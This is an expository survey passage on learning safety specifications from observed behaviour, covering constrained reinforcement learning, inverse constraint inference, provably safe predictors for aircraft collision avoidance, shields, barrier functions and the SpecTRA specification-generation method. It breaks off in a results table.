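# Learning safety specifications from observed behaviour

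## Output specifications and what observed behaviour can say about them

A safety specification is a precise statement of what a system must never do or must always keep true, such as "the car never exceeds 80 km/h" or "the robot arm never enters the space above the operator's chair". Engineers express these statements mathematically so that other tools can use them. For example, a program that tries to prove a controller safe has to determine, for any behaviour the controller might produce, whether it breaks the rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, treats the specification as one component of any such guarantee. The others include a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification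 within that model. If the specification is faulty, the verifier can still produce a valid proof that the system meets it, but the system may be unsafe.

Someone has to specify which outputs are acceptable, and often nobody can. Many of these cases have plenty of records of people or machines behaving acceptably, so researchers have tried to infer the rule from that behaviour.

### The forms a specification takes

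An output specification for a system $f$ requires that whenever the input $x$ lies in a set $A$, the output $f(x)$ lies in a set $B$. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a network from the car maker Audi that takes camera images and computes the next point on the road for the car to head for. One of the paper's specifications is that if the image shows a road bending strongly to the right, the network never proposes steering strongly to the left. Here $A$ is the set of images showing a strong right bend, and $B$ is the set of outputs that don't steer strongly left. $B$ is easy to write down because a few linear inequalities on the network's outputs pick out strong left steering, but $A$ is hard to write down, for reasons given below.

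An output specification covers only a system's inputs and outputs. It can require a steering command to lie within bounds, but often the real concern is what happens afterwards, such as whether the car hits something. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule about outcomes needs a world model to connect the command to its consequences. When a system acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next, the rule has to cover whole runs.

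*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven mathematical forms that such a rule can take. A designer can name a set of forbidden states and limit either how often the system enters it or the probability that it ever does. She can attach a cost to each risky action and cap the total. She can also set a cap at every step and let it vary over time, which suits a speed limit that changes along the drive. Outside these seven, the survey mentions formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for order and timing, which can express rules such as "the gripper stays closed until the part is on the table". A forbidden set, or a limit on an accumulated cost, is usually called a constraint.

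Some of these forms convert into others. A forbidden set becomes a cost if every step inside it costs 1 and every step outside costs 0. The average number of forbidden steps in a run is never smaller than the probability of at least one such step, so a designer who wants to limit that probability to 1% can cap the average at 0.01 instead. This rules out some policies that would have met the original limit, but it makes the problem much easier to solve.

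### Maximising reward under a cost limit

Most research on inferring constraints models step-by-step decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state (say, a car's position and speed) and takes an action (brake, accelerate). The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The system also receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

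A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c$ for each state and action, and a limit $d$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the most common mathematical framework for safe reinforcement learning. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

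Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and action at step $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many runs under that policy, and the factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, gives later steps less weight. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the accumulated cost, on average, at or below $d$. The functions $r$ and $c$ and the number $d$ are given in advance. The pair $c$ and $d$ is the safety specification, and no algorithm can start solving the problem without it.

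If the cost is added to the reward as a penalty, the textbook warns, a car with a penalty of 100 for collisions may still collide if it expects to gain more than 100 elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the difference between a penalty and a constraint appears only in a new setting. A short path earns 10 and a detour earns 9, and the experts always take the detour. A learner can explain this by forbidding some state on the short path, or by subtracting, say, 1.5 from the reward for entering it (the survey doesn't give an exact figure), which leaves the short path worth 8.5. Both explanations reproduce the experts' behaviour perfectly. If the detour earns only 8 in a new setting with the same two paths, the learner with the constraint still takes it, but the learner with the penalty takes the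 short path, through the state the experts avoided, because 8.5 is more than 8.

A constraint can be hard or soft. A hard constraint holds in every run, while a soft one holds on average, so some runs may exceed the limit if enough others stay under it. The formula above is soft whenever $d$ is larger than the lowest cost any run can have. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference with a toy problem in which every move to the left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, until the agent moves right and the damage ends. Under a hard limit of five units, the best policy is to move left five times and then right, so every run ends with five units of damage. Under a limit of five on average, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 each time. From that probability, one can calculate that about one run in six ends with no damage and about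 one in six with ten units or more.

So we may learn little about the next run from a statement like "the agent satisfies its safety constraint". *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that many algorithms cap the expected cost without guaranteeing anything about a single trajectory. A compromise, which *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its cases, is to require the system to stay inside the safe set for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, for some small $\delta$. Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter forms of the constraint usually mean giving up some reward.

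### Why the specification is often missing

For many systems, it is clear what the specification should be. Dalrymple and colleagues call writing specifications routine in automated controller design, and mention collision avoidance for robots and keeping a drone inside a safe region. Specifications are harder to write when the right limit depends on circumstances, or when the rule contains a word that nobody knows how to define.

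Liu and colleagues use the example of the distance between cars during a highway merge. A small gap is acceptable in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but the gap has to be larger on a wet road with fast, sparse traffic. An experienced driver makes this adjustment routinely but would struggle to write it as a function of rain, speed and congestion. Comfort is even harder to specify, since passengers disagree about which manoeuvres are unpleasant. Even when each rule is easy to state, there may be too many of them. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) make this point in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* about a robot that performs many tasks.

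Images pose a different obstacle. Anyone can see whether a road bends to the right, but the network's input is a list of up to millions of pixel values. A specification over that input would need conditions on those values that hold for every picture of a right-hand bend, in any light and weather, and for no other picture. Cheng and colleagues consider this practically impossible. They asked for human labels instead (bend or no bend) and trained a small classifier on the network's late-stage signals to stand in for the set A.

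This let them prove that the network never proposes steering far to the left on a right-hand bend, provided its internal signals stay within the range seen in the training data. They could not prove that it never proposes going straight on at such a bend. For one other property, traffic in the adjacent lanes, the classifier did about as well as random guessing. The proof also doesn't cover images whose bend the classifier fails to recognise, so if such misses have probability $\gamma$ (not the discount factor above), the guarantee holds with probability $1-\gamma$ at best.

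### Three cars on a road

Suppose we have only an unlabelled record of what happened. A roadside camera records three cars at 62, 70 and 78 km/h. All three drivers know the speed limit and obey it, but the person reading the record doesn't know the limit and has to infer it from the speeds.

The record only rules out limits below 78. "At most 75" does not fit, for example, because the third car would have broken it. "At most 78", "at most 80", "at most 130" and "no limit" all fit. A fourth car at 79 would rule out "at most 78" as well, but "at most 130" will still fit however many law-abiding cars we observe.

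The three speeds are observational data, which record behaviour that the learner neither chose nor caused. They are also positive-only data, because they include acceptable behaviour and no violations. A demonstration is a single recorded run that the learner assumes obeys the unknown rule. A trace is a time-ordered record of the states, events or actions in a run.

The argument also applies beyond cars. Let $S$ be the set of acceptable behaviours, $D$ the set of recorded behaviours and $H$ the set that a candidate specification allows. The demonstrators comply, so $D \subseteq S$. The candidate is consistent with the record exactly when $D \subseteq H$. If the candidate allows every acceptable behaviour and some unacceptable ones, then $D \subseteq S \subseteq H$, so no amount of data from compliant demonstrators can rule it out. Such data can rule out a candidate that is too loose in one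 place and too strict in another, but only because of where it is too strict, and correcting that leaves the loose part unchanged.

Chou and colleagues counted the candidate forbidden areas in a small example. An agent moves from a start to a goal on a 5 by 5 grid and has to avoid a U-shaped forbidden area. Each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, so there are $2^{25}$ candidates, about 34 million. One safe demonstration reduces the number to 262,144, two to 4,096, three to 1,024 and four to 256. The four demonstrations show that 17 cells are safe but leave the other eight undetermined, so $2^8 = 256$ candidates remain. One of these has no forbidden cells.

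All of this assumes that the demonstrators comply with the specification. If the data included one driver going 95, the learner would rule out the true limit of 80 and keep only limits of 95 or higher.

### What can narrow the choice

Suppose a camera records two hundred cars on a road, most of them travelling between 76 and 80 km/h and none faster. Any sensible person would conclude that the limit is 80, but this conclusion relies on a belief that doesn't come from the record, that drivers like to go fast and would have gone faster if they had been free to. Given that belief, a limit would explain why so many speeds are just below 80.

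Even the three cars give some evidence about the limit if we assume something about how drivers choose their speeds. For illustration, suppose each driver is equally likely to choose any permitted speed above 60 km/h. Then the three recorded speeds are about 43 times as likely under a limit of 80 as under a limit of 130, because the permitted range is 20 km/h wide under the first limit and 70 km/h wide under the second, and $(70/20)^3 \approx 43$. The same calculation barely distinguishes a limit of 78 from one of 80. Researchers who infer constraints usually make a more careful assumption of this kind, often the maximum-entropy model, in which runs with more reward are exponentially more likely.

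On the grid, Chou and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes the shortest permitted route, so every shorter route the demonstrator passed up must run through a forbidden cell. With these inferred violations added, four demonstrations leave 3 candidates, down from 256. No further demonstration can distinguish these three, because they differ over two cells and no task has a shorter route that passes through just one of them. More generally, if the agent can move at most $\Delta x$ per step, the method can establish with certainty only the outermost layer of the forbidden area, of thickness $\Delta x$, however many demonstrations there are. A demonstrator who travels in a straight line reveals nothing about what is forbidden, because there is no shorter route to pass up.

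The assumption can also be wrong. If the two hundred vehicles were lorries that could not go faster than 80, their speeds would bunch in the same way without any limit. The inference also fails if drivers like 78 because it saves fuel. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) takes the reward as known because many combinations of reward and constraint generate the same trajectories. Most work in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the field that infers the constraints a demonstrator obeyed, makes the same simplification. But a reward can be as hard to write down as a constraint. For rewards learned from data, Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources leave an ambiguity that even infinitely many observations would not remove.

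People are not perfect optimisers either, so Chou and colleagues had to relax the rule when they recorded human steering in a driving simulator. They counted a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90% of the human route's cost. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that it was unsafe fell steadily from one to zero. The inferred area had the largest error of all their experiments. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, are more cautious about such inferred violations. They treat the runs of a reward-seeking policy as an unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe runs, which a later step separates.

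Another way to choose among the remaining specifications is to prefer the tightest or the simplest, but these preferences easily conflict. For the three cars, the tightest limit is 78, which forbids a legal 79, and the simplest answer is "no limit". Similarly, in temporal logic, the smallest formula that fits any set of positive examples is "true", as *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) points out. On a grid, forbidding every cell that no demonstrator visited always fits but is nearly always useless. Liu and colleagues describe a common compromise, which is to forbid as few states and actions as possible while still explaining the expert's detours. This works only with a known reward, because without one no detour needs explaining and the smallest constraint is no constraint.

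Information about bad behaviour narrows down the specification most directly. If the police stop a car for speeding at 84 km/h, the limit is at least 78 and below 84, which rules out "at most 130" and "no limit". Observing even a million cars that obey the limit could not rule these out. Labelling violations takes human effort, though, and someone must first commit or simulate them.

Labels also do not fully determine a cost function. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn one from human judgements of which of two runs is safer and whether a given run is safe at all. The standard statistical model for such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, is good at ranking runs, but a soft constraint caps the average cost, which depends on how bad the bad runs are. In an invented example, nine runs have a true cost of 1, a tenth has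 a true cost of 40, and the limit on the average is 4. The true average is 4.9, so the policy is unsafe. A learned cost that gives the bad run a 10 ranks all ten runs correctly and puts the bad one on the correct side of the limit, yet its average is 1.9 and the policy passes. Li, Ruan and Geng argue that real costs tend to be lopsided in this way, because one collision leaves a robot in a position where further collisions are likely. They therefore push the estimated cost of unsafe runs beyond the limit by some margin. In their experiments this improved the match with the true constraint, though the labels alone do not determine how large the margin should be.

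### Two ways of being wrong

An inferred specification is over-permissive if it allows something unsafe and over-restrictive if it forbids something safe. On a road with a speed limit of 80, "at most 130" is over-permissive and "at most 78" is over-restrictive. The same specification can contain both errors in different places.

Learning a limit that is too low does less harm than learning one that is too high, and the mistake is easier to detect. If a car learns a limit of 78, it arrives slightly late, its owner sees other cars overtake it legally, and one more observation at 79 corrects the mistake. A car with a learned limit of 130 shows no problem until it reaches a bend built for 80, and further observation of lawful drivers would not have corrected the error. Every tool that relies on the specification also passes the error on, so a verifier will certify the car as safe at 120.

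A method described as conservative may forbid too little or too much, depending on how the word is used. Chou and colleagues call their estimate of the forbidden area conservative because, under stated conditions, every cell it marks as unsafe really is unsafe. This protects against over-restriction, but Chou and colleagues report that the marked area tends to be considerably smaller than the true one, so a robot that treated all the unmarked cells as free could drive into an obstacle the method had not identified. Wachi and colleagues use "conservative" in the opposite sense, for a constraint that admits fewer policies than the original.

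Over-restriction can also be harmful. A robot restricted to the places its demonstrators entered cannot go around a box left in the corridor, and a car trained on drivers who never crossed the centre line may fail to cross it to avoid a collision.

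## Aircraft collision avoidance: safe learning with a specification given in advance

When two aircraft come too close, an onboard collision avoidance system advises the pilot to climb, descend or carry on. The safety specification already exists, because engineers have defined the event that must not happen and have equations for how aircraft move. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020) used such a specification in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* to build a neural network that cannot give forbidden advice, whatever it learns from its training data. They first presented this work at a 2019 workshop.

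### How the safe predictor works

The designer starts with a list of $c$ output specifications, or rules, each given by an input set $A_i$ and an output set $B_i$. The goal is a predictor $F$ that obeys all the rules.

Mell and colleagues build $F$ from several trainable models, one for each combination of rules that can apply together. Two rules give up to four combinations: neither applies, only rule 1, only rule 2, or both. A string of bits $b$ labels each combination, so $b = 10$ means rule 1 applies and rule 2 doesn't. The model $G_b$ can only produce outputs that satisfy every rule marked 1 in its label. If the model is a neural network, a final step moves the network's result into the permitted set.

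Next comes a proximity function $\varsigma_i$ for each rule. It is 0 everywhere inside $A_i$ and rises towards 1 as the input moves away:

$$\varsigma_i(x) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d(x,A_i)}{\sigma_1}\right)^{\sigma_2}\right]$$

Here $d(x, A_i)$ is the distance from $x$ to the set, and the constants $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ determine how quickly the rule's influence fades. The proximity functions determine how much weight each model gets, and $F$ is the weighted average of the models' outputs:

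$$w_b(x) = \prod_{i:\,b_i=0} \varsigma_i(x) \prod_{i:\,b_i=1} \big(1-\varsigma_i(x)\big), \qquad F(x) = \frac{\sum_b w_b(x)\,G_b(x)}{\sum_b w_b(x)}$$

One of the paper's synthetic tests has two rules. Inputs in $A_1$ must give outputs between 0.7 and 1, and inputs in $A_2$ must give outputs between 0.5 and 0.8. For an input inside $A_1$ and some way outside $A_2$, $\varsigma_1$ is 0 and $\varsigma_2$ might be 0.6. Models 00 and 01 do not enforce rule 1, so their weights contain the factor $\varsigma_1$ and are zero. Model 10 has weight 0.6 and model 11 has weight 0.4. If they output 0.95 and 0.75, the prediction is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.87$, which satisfies rule 1.

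The general proof follows the same steps. If $x$ lies in $A_i$, then $\varsigma_i(x) = 0$, so every model that ignores rule $i$ has zero weight. All the remaining models satisfy rule $i$, so their outputs lie in $B_i$. $F(x)$ is a weighted average of those outputs, so it also lies in $B_i$ if $B_i$ is convex, meaning that $B_i$ contains the line segment between any two of its points.

The proof uses convexity only in this last step, but would fail without it. Suppose an obstacle is directly ahead of a car, and the rule permits steering left (−1) or right (+1) but not going straight (0). If one model steers left and another steers right, both obey the rule, but their equally weighted average is 0, and the car hits the obstacle.

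The proof doesn't depend on how well the models have learned their task, so $F$ obeys the rules with any parameters, both before and throughout training. This is useful for a system that keeps learning while it operates. The drawback is that $c$ rules can require up to $2^c$ models, though Mell and colleagues expect that in real applications many combinations of rules never occur and need no model.

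### Where the aircraft specification came from

The US Federal Aviation Administration's new collision avoidance system, ACAS X, originally used an enormous look-up table containing a score for each possible advisory in each situation. Researchers then proposed compressing the table into a neural network, which needs far less memory but may give different advice from the table. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) presents VerticalCAS, a highly simplified, open-source version of the system created to study this problem. Its inputs are the two aircraft's vertical speeds, their difference in altitude, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. It scores nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not climb" and "climb at least 1500 ft/min", and issues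 the one with the highest score.

The specification for VerticalCAS starts from the definition of a near mid-air collision, in which the other aircraft is within 100 feet vertically when horizontal separation runs out. Because this definition describes an outcome, relating it to an advisory requires a model of the aircraft's motion. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes a linear model with one-second steps, matching how often the system updates its advice. With the definition and such a model, one can calculate the situations in which issuing a given advisory would leave no later advisory able to prevent a near mid-air collision. In those situations the advisory is "unsafeable", a term from earlier work on ACAS X by Jeannin and colleagues.

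So $A_i$ is the unsafeable region for advisory $i$, and $B_i$ would ideally be the set of score lists in which advisory $i$ isn't the highest, but that set isn't convex. With three advisories, the first is below another in both (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3), but it is the highest in their average, (2, 1.5, 1.5). Mell and colleagues therefore require the unsafeable advisory to have the lowest score, which gives a convex set. This forbids some acceptable outputs, such as ranking the unsafeable advisory fourth out of nine, but that matters little because the pilot only hears the advisory with the highest score.

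Julian and colleagues had already used a verification program to check ordinary neural networks for VerticalCAS. Mell and colleagues report that this check found thousands of situations in which the networks gave unsafeable advice. They compared an ordinary network with their safe predictor on two parts of the data, one where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and one where it was "climb at 1500 ft/min".

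| Previous advisory | Network | Accuracy | Unsafeable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Ordinary | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| Clear of conflict | Safe predictor | 96.69% | 0.00% |
| Climb at 1500 ft/min | Ordinary | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| Climb at 1500 ft/min | Safe predictor | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The ordinary network gave unsafeable advice in about one situation in 450 after "clear of conflict" and one in 500 after "climb". The safe predictor gave none, but the theorem had already ruled out violations, so this result only confirms that the program worked as intended. The accuracy figures are more informative. They indicate that making the predictor safe reduced its accuracy little or not at all in this case, though they come from a single split of the data. The safe predictor is also much larger. It needed 30 models, which share their first four layers, and has 2,880 nodes, compared with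 270 for the ordinary network. The extra size may account for its higher accuracy after "climb".

### When the pairs are wrong or missing

Training adjusts the models $G_b$ and the constants in the proximity functions, but not the pairs $(A_i, B_i)$. If the designer has no pairs to supply, the construction reduces to one model with unrestricted output, which is an ordinary network. If two rules contradict each other, the designer finds out immediately because no output satisfies both, but the designer gets no such warning about a rule that is consistent but wrong.

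Suppose an aircraft is five seconds from losing horizontal separation with another that is flying level at the same altitude. The model of motion assumes that an aircraft told to climb at 1500 ft/min, or 25 feet per second, does so at once. After five seconds it would be 125 feet higher and clear of the 100-foot limit, so "climb" lies outside the unsafeable region and the predictor may advise it. But if the real aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 1000 ft/min, it gains 83 feet. The result is a near mid-air collision, even though the predictor met its specification and the theorem is still true.

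One way to deal with this is to find out how wrong the model of motion can be before the guarantee fails. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) does this for VerticalCAS and a companion system for horizontal turns. It first verifies that both are safe under assumed limits on how the aircraft move, then relaxes the limits until the proof fails, which gives a range of accelerations and turn rates within which the system is safe. This makes the guarantee more useful but does not change the definition of a near collision.

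Verification after training also needs a specification given in advance. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks collision avoidance networks against a set of permitted manoeuvres that other researchers had already proved safe. The check succeeded for two advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend". It also found a case in which the network issued an advisory to climb at 1500 ft/min or more, then reversed it to a descent at that rate. Without the set of permitted manoeuvres, there would have been no basis for classing the reversal as an error.

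### Other methods that need a specification

One can also train a network, check it and retrain it on its mistakes, instead of building the rules into it. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023) automate this loop in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*. A verifier either proves that the network meets its specification or finds inputs for which the network fails, and these counterexamples are used in the next round of training. One of their five applications predicts how many rows a database query will return. Its specification is that if one query asks for a subset of what another asks for, the network must not predict more rows for the first query than for the second.

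Wei and colleagues wrote the specifications for all five applications themselves, and the training depends heavily on them. In their toy example, inputs below 10 must give outputs below 10. If the network outputs 20 for the input 5, that is wrong, but neither the rule nor the training data contains the right output, so the program penalises the network by the amount its output exceeds 10. For the database queries, an ordinary network was right on 88.9% of normal test data but only 1.6% of the counterexamples, which are inputs on which networks had failed during verification. The verified network scored 88.0% and 100%. Because of how the counterexamples were collected, the 1.6% score greatly exaggerates how often an ordinary network would go wrong in use, but it does show that a network can perform well on typical data without having learned the rule.

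Constrained reinforcement learning, as formulated in the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also needs its cost function and limit in advance. Zhou and Li (2017) argue in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* that measuring the cost from experience instead would require real failures to happen before anyone could assess the damage.

A shield is a filter between a learning system and its environment. It blocks any action that would break a rule and lets the learner choose among the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that constructs shields from a specification in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, and in all the paper's experiments the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The main downside, according to the paper, is that someone has to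 provide an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) extends shields to environments whose inner workings are unknown, but the specification is still an input. The specification is a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states, some of them safe, that changes state with each event. Once the automaton leaves the safe states, it can never return, so a single violation makes the whole run unsafe. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses specifications that leave some of the numbers open, but someone still has to decide the form of the rule.

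### Safe demonstrations, unsafe imitation

A learner might not need a specification if it can imitate people who behave safely. Zhou and Li tested this with apprenticeship learning, in which the learner assumes that an expert is maximising an unknown reward, estimates that reward from demonstrations and then finds a policy that earns a high reward under the estimate. Their example is an 8 by 8 grid with a start, a goal and some unsafe cells. The agent moves in a random direction 20% of the time, so even the expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

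Zhou and Li trained the learner on 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The learned policy entered one with probability 82.6%. The estimated reward was high at the goal but treated unsafe cells like any other unrewarding cells, so the policy received no extra penalty for entering them.

Zhou and Li blame the lack of negative examples. The demonstrations were also unrepresentative, since a policy that strays in a quarter of its runs would practically never produce 10,000 clean runs in a row unless someone had removed the bad ones. The experiment shows that safe demonstrations alone are not enough to produce a safe policy. It doesn't show that every imitator would fail in this way, because another learner might have learned more from the expert's detours.

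The solution is to add a specification that the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps must be at most a limit $p^*$. A program called a model checker calculates this probability for each policy the learner proposes. If the probability is too high, the program returns a counterexample, in this case a set of paths into unsafe cells whose combined probability exceeds the limit. The learner then looks for a policy that resembles the expert's and differs as much as possible from the counterexamples. The final policy entered unsafe cells with probability 19.0% when the limit was 20%, and 4.2% when it was 5%.

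Zhou and Li found a similar pattern when the task was balancing a pole on a moving cart. A state was unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was too far out on the same side. After 2,000 safe demonstrations, the imitator kept the pole up for 165 steps on average but had a 49.1% chance of entering an unsafe state. With a limit of 25% on that chance, it fell to 9.3% and the average fell to 136 steps. With a limit of 5%, the chance was 0.04% and the average was 83 steps. They had to build the model of the cart from sampled data, so these probabilities are only as accurate as that model.

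The demonstrations cannot determine the limit $p^*$. Even someone who knew the expert's policy exactly would learn only that its risk is 24.6%, which a limit of 20% would rule out. Zhou and Li note that people may choose or revise the limit after the learning is finished.

### Barrier functions learned from safe driving

A method from control theory looks at first as if it avoids the problem. A barrier function $h$ assigns a number to every state of a system, positive inside some region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Suppose that at every state in the region the controller can choose an action that satisfies

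$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Then $h$ may fall quickly deep inside the region but can't fall at all on the edge, so the system never leaves. The function is a certificate that the system stays inside the region, but it doesn't establish that the region is safe.

In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) learn $h$ from recordings of an expert. They draw a small ball around each recorded state and call the union of the balls $D$. They add a thin layer of points just outside $D$ and label them unsafe. Then they train $h$ to be positive on recorded states away from the edge of $D$, to be negative on the layer, and to satisfy the condition on $\dot h$ when the controller does what the expert did. They can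 prove that the car stays inside a region $C$ within $D$ if the recordings are dense enough, $h$ doesn't change too sharply, and the error in the model of the car has a known bound.

To conclude that the car is safe, Lindemann and colleagues also need $D$ to lie within the set $S$ of states that really are safe. They call $S$ the geometric safe set and assume it is specified in advance, for example as the set of states in which vehicles keep a minimum distance. If the balls around the recorded states extend outside $S$, the researchers shrink the balls or leave out the recordings nearest the edge of $S$, and both remedies require knowing where that edge is.

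The points labelled unsafe don't provide this information, because nobody observed anything going wrong there. In a lane-keeping test in the driving simulator CARLA, Lindemann and colleagues relabelled the outermost 40% of the safe recordings as unsafe, although the expert, a control program, had driven safely through all of them. The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the theorem, because it may be impossible to meet all the theorem's conditions, and their algorithm accepts a function that comes close enough to meeting them. On a test course that had supplied no training data, one run with the learned function ended in a collision.

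Without $S$, the theorem would guarantee only that the car stays close to where the expert drove. That is nearly the same as forbidding every grid cell that no demonstrator visited, and it also forbids much that is safe.

### Specifying the whole system instead

The learned component may not need its own specification. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) agree that some components are hard, and perhaps in some cases impossible, to specify, such as the program that distinguishes people from other objects in a self-driving car's camera images. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the entire system instead, for example by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This rule doesn't refer to cameras or neural networks. For testing the learned component, they think a "likely specification", which a program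 could infer from recorded behaviour, would be enough.

Collision avoidance shows how well a specification given in advance can work. The 100-foot rule is a short, easily understood specification for the whole system of two aircraft and their pilots. The motion of the aircraft is simple enough to model, so a program can use this rule to calculate the unsafeable regions, which are a specification for the network that nobody could have drawn by hand.

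City traffic is much harder to model, as Seshia and colleagues acknowledge. It may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables. The usual remedy in verification is to allow for every possible behaviour, but in traffic this produces so many false alarms that the result is useless. They propose that the car should identify the assumptions about its surroundings that its safety depends on, and monitor them as it drives. They doubt that a driving system can be designed to be correct from the start, and recommend combining advance checks with monitoring on the road and a simpler, verified backup controller.

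The car also has to measure its distance from other objects, using the component that nobody could specify. If that component fails to recognise a pedestrian, the car can keep its distance from everything it has detected and still hit the pedestrian. Checking the whole system against the true positions of people and vehicles, for instance in a simulator, would catch this. A merely likely specification can therefore be good enough for the component. If it is wrong, engineers may waste time on false alarms or miss a fault, but the check of the whole system can still reveal the resulting collision. If they test only the component, nothing will correct a mistake in the inferred specification.

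A system-level specification also needs the right number. Seshia and colleagues consider the minimum-distance rule straightforward to write, and its form is, but choosing the distance can be harder. People could settle on 100 feet for aircraft, but even experienced drivers would struggle to state the right distance for cars merging on a motorway. An engineer might turn to recordings of good drivers, but these can't rule out a required gap that is too small, just as the three cars could not rule out a speed limit that was too high.

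## Neural networks in computer systems and vision: generating input-output specifications

The aircraft specification began with an agreed definition of a near collision, but many neural networks do jobs that have no such definition. A video player, for example, downloads a film in short chunks and must choose the picture quality of each. If it chooses high quality on a slow connection, playback stalls, and if it chooses low quality on a fast one, the picture is needlessly poor. In most situations, though, nobody can say that a particular choice is incorrect.

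A specification for such a network can still consist of pairs $(A, B)$, where every input in $A$ must produce an output in $B$. Researchers have generated these pairs from older programs that engineers trust, from recorded data, and from signals inside the network. In each case the specification can inherit faults from its source.

### Learning rules from older programs

Neural networks in computer systems often replace rule-based programs that engineers have tested and used for years. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats these older programs, called references, as a proxy for correct behaviour. Its method, SpecTRA, needs only logs of what the references did, so it also works when nobody can read or run the references' code.

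The main example is Pensieve, a neural network that chooses among six bitrates (300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kbps) for the next four-second chunk of video. Of the two references, one chooses mainly by the buffer (the seconds of video already downloaded) and the other plans ahead with a model of the connection.

SpecTRA describes each situation by the buffer and the last three download times. It divides the range of each of these four numbers into 100 equal parts, which splits the space of situations into small boxes. It keeps only the boxes in which the logs contain enough observations of both references. For each remaining box, it lists every bitrate that either reference chose. If one reference chose 300 and the other chose 300 or 750, the list is 300 and 750. If the list contains all six bitrates, SpecTRA discards the box because the list doesn't rule out any bitrate.

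SpecTRA then merges the boxes into rules. It goes through the possible sets of bitrates, smallest first. For each set, it takes the boxes whose listed bitrates are all in the set, looks for dense clusters of them and draws the smallest four-dimensional rectangle around each cluster. The rectangle becomes $A$, and the bitrates listed in the cluster become $B$. One rule applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds, the last two downloads took 2.8 to 6.6 seconds each, and the one before them took 5.4 to 9.2 seconds. It allows only 300 and 750 kbps, which makes sense when little video is buffered and downloads are slow.

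Chaudhary and colleagues want each rule to cover a minimum share of the boxes (1% in this experiment) and to allow no more than a set number of outputs (five of the six bitrates). Together, the rules should cover as many boxes as possible. Among the sets of rules $\Psi$ that meet these conditions, the best one has the smallest total volume:

$$\min_{\Psi}\ \sum_{S\in\Psi}\ \prod_{i}\,(r_{S,i}-l_{S,i})$$

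Here $l_{S,i}$ and $r_{S,i}$ are the lower and upper limits that rule $S$ places on input $i$. Small volume matters because the rectangle around a cluster usually contains boxes that weren't in the cluster, and the rule restricts the output there without evidence. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so the clustering approximates it.

SpecTRA produced 30 rules for video in under 30 seconds. Chaudhary and colleagues also applied it to congestion control, where a program decides how fast to send data over a shared network. The neural network there is Aurora, and the references are two widely used algorithms, BBR and Cubic. To judge the rules, they measured support, the share of situations to which at least one rule applies, and confidence, the share of those situations in which the system's output satisfies every rule that applies. These are the results on test data:

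| Task | System | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Buffer-based reference | 96% | 100% |
| Video | Planning reference | 59% | 87% |
| Video | Pensieve (three sizes) | 13–26% | 97–99% |
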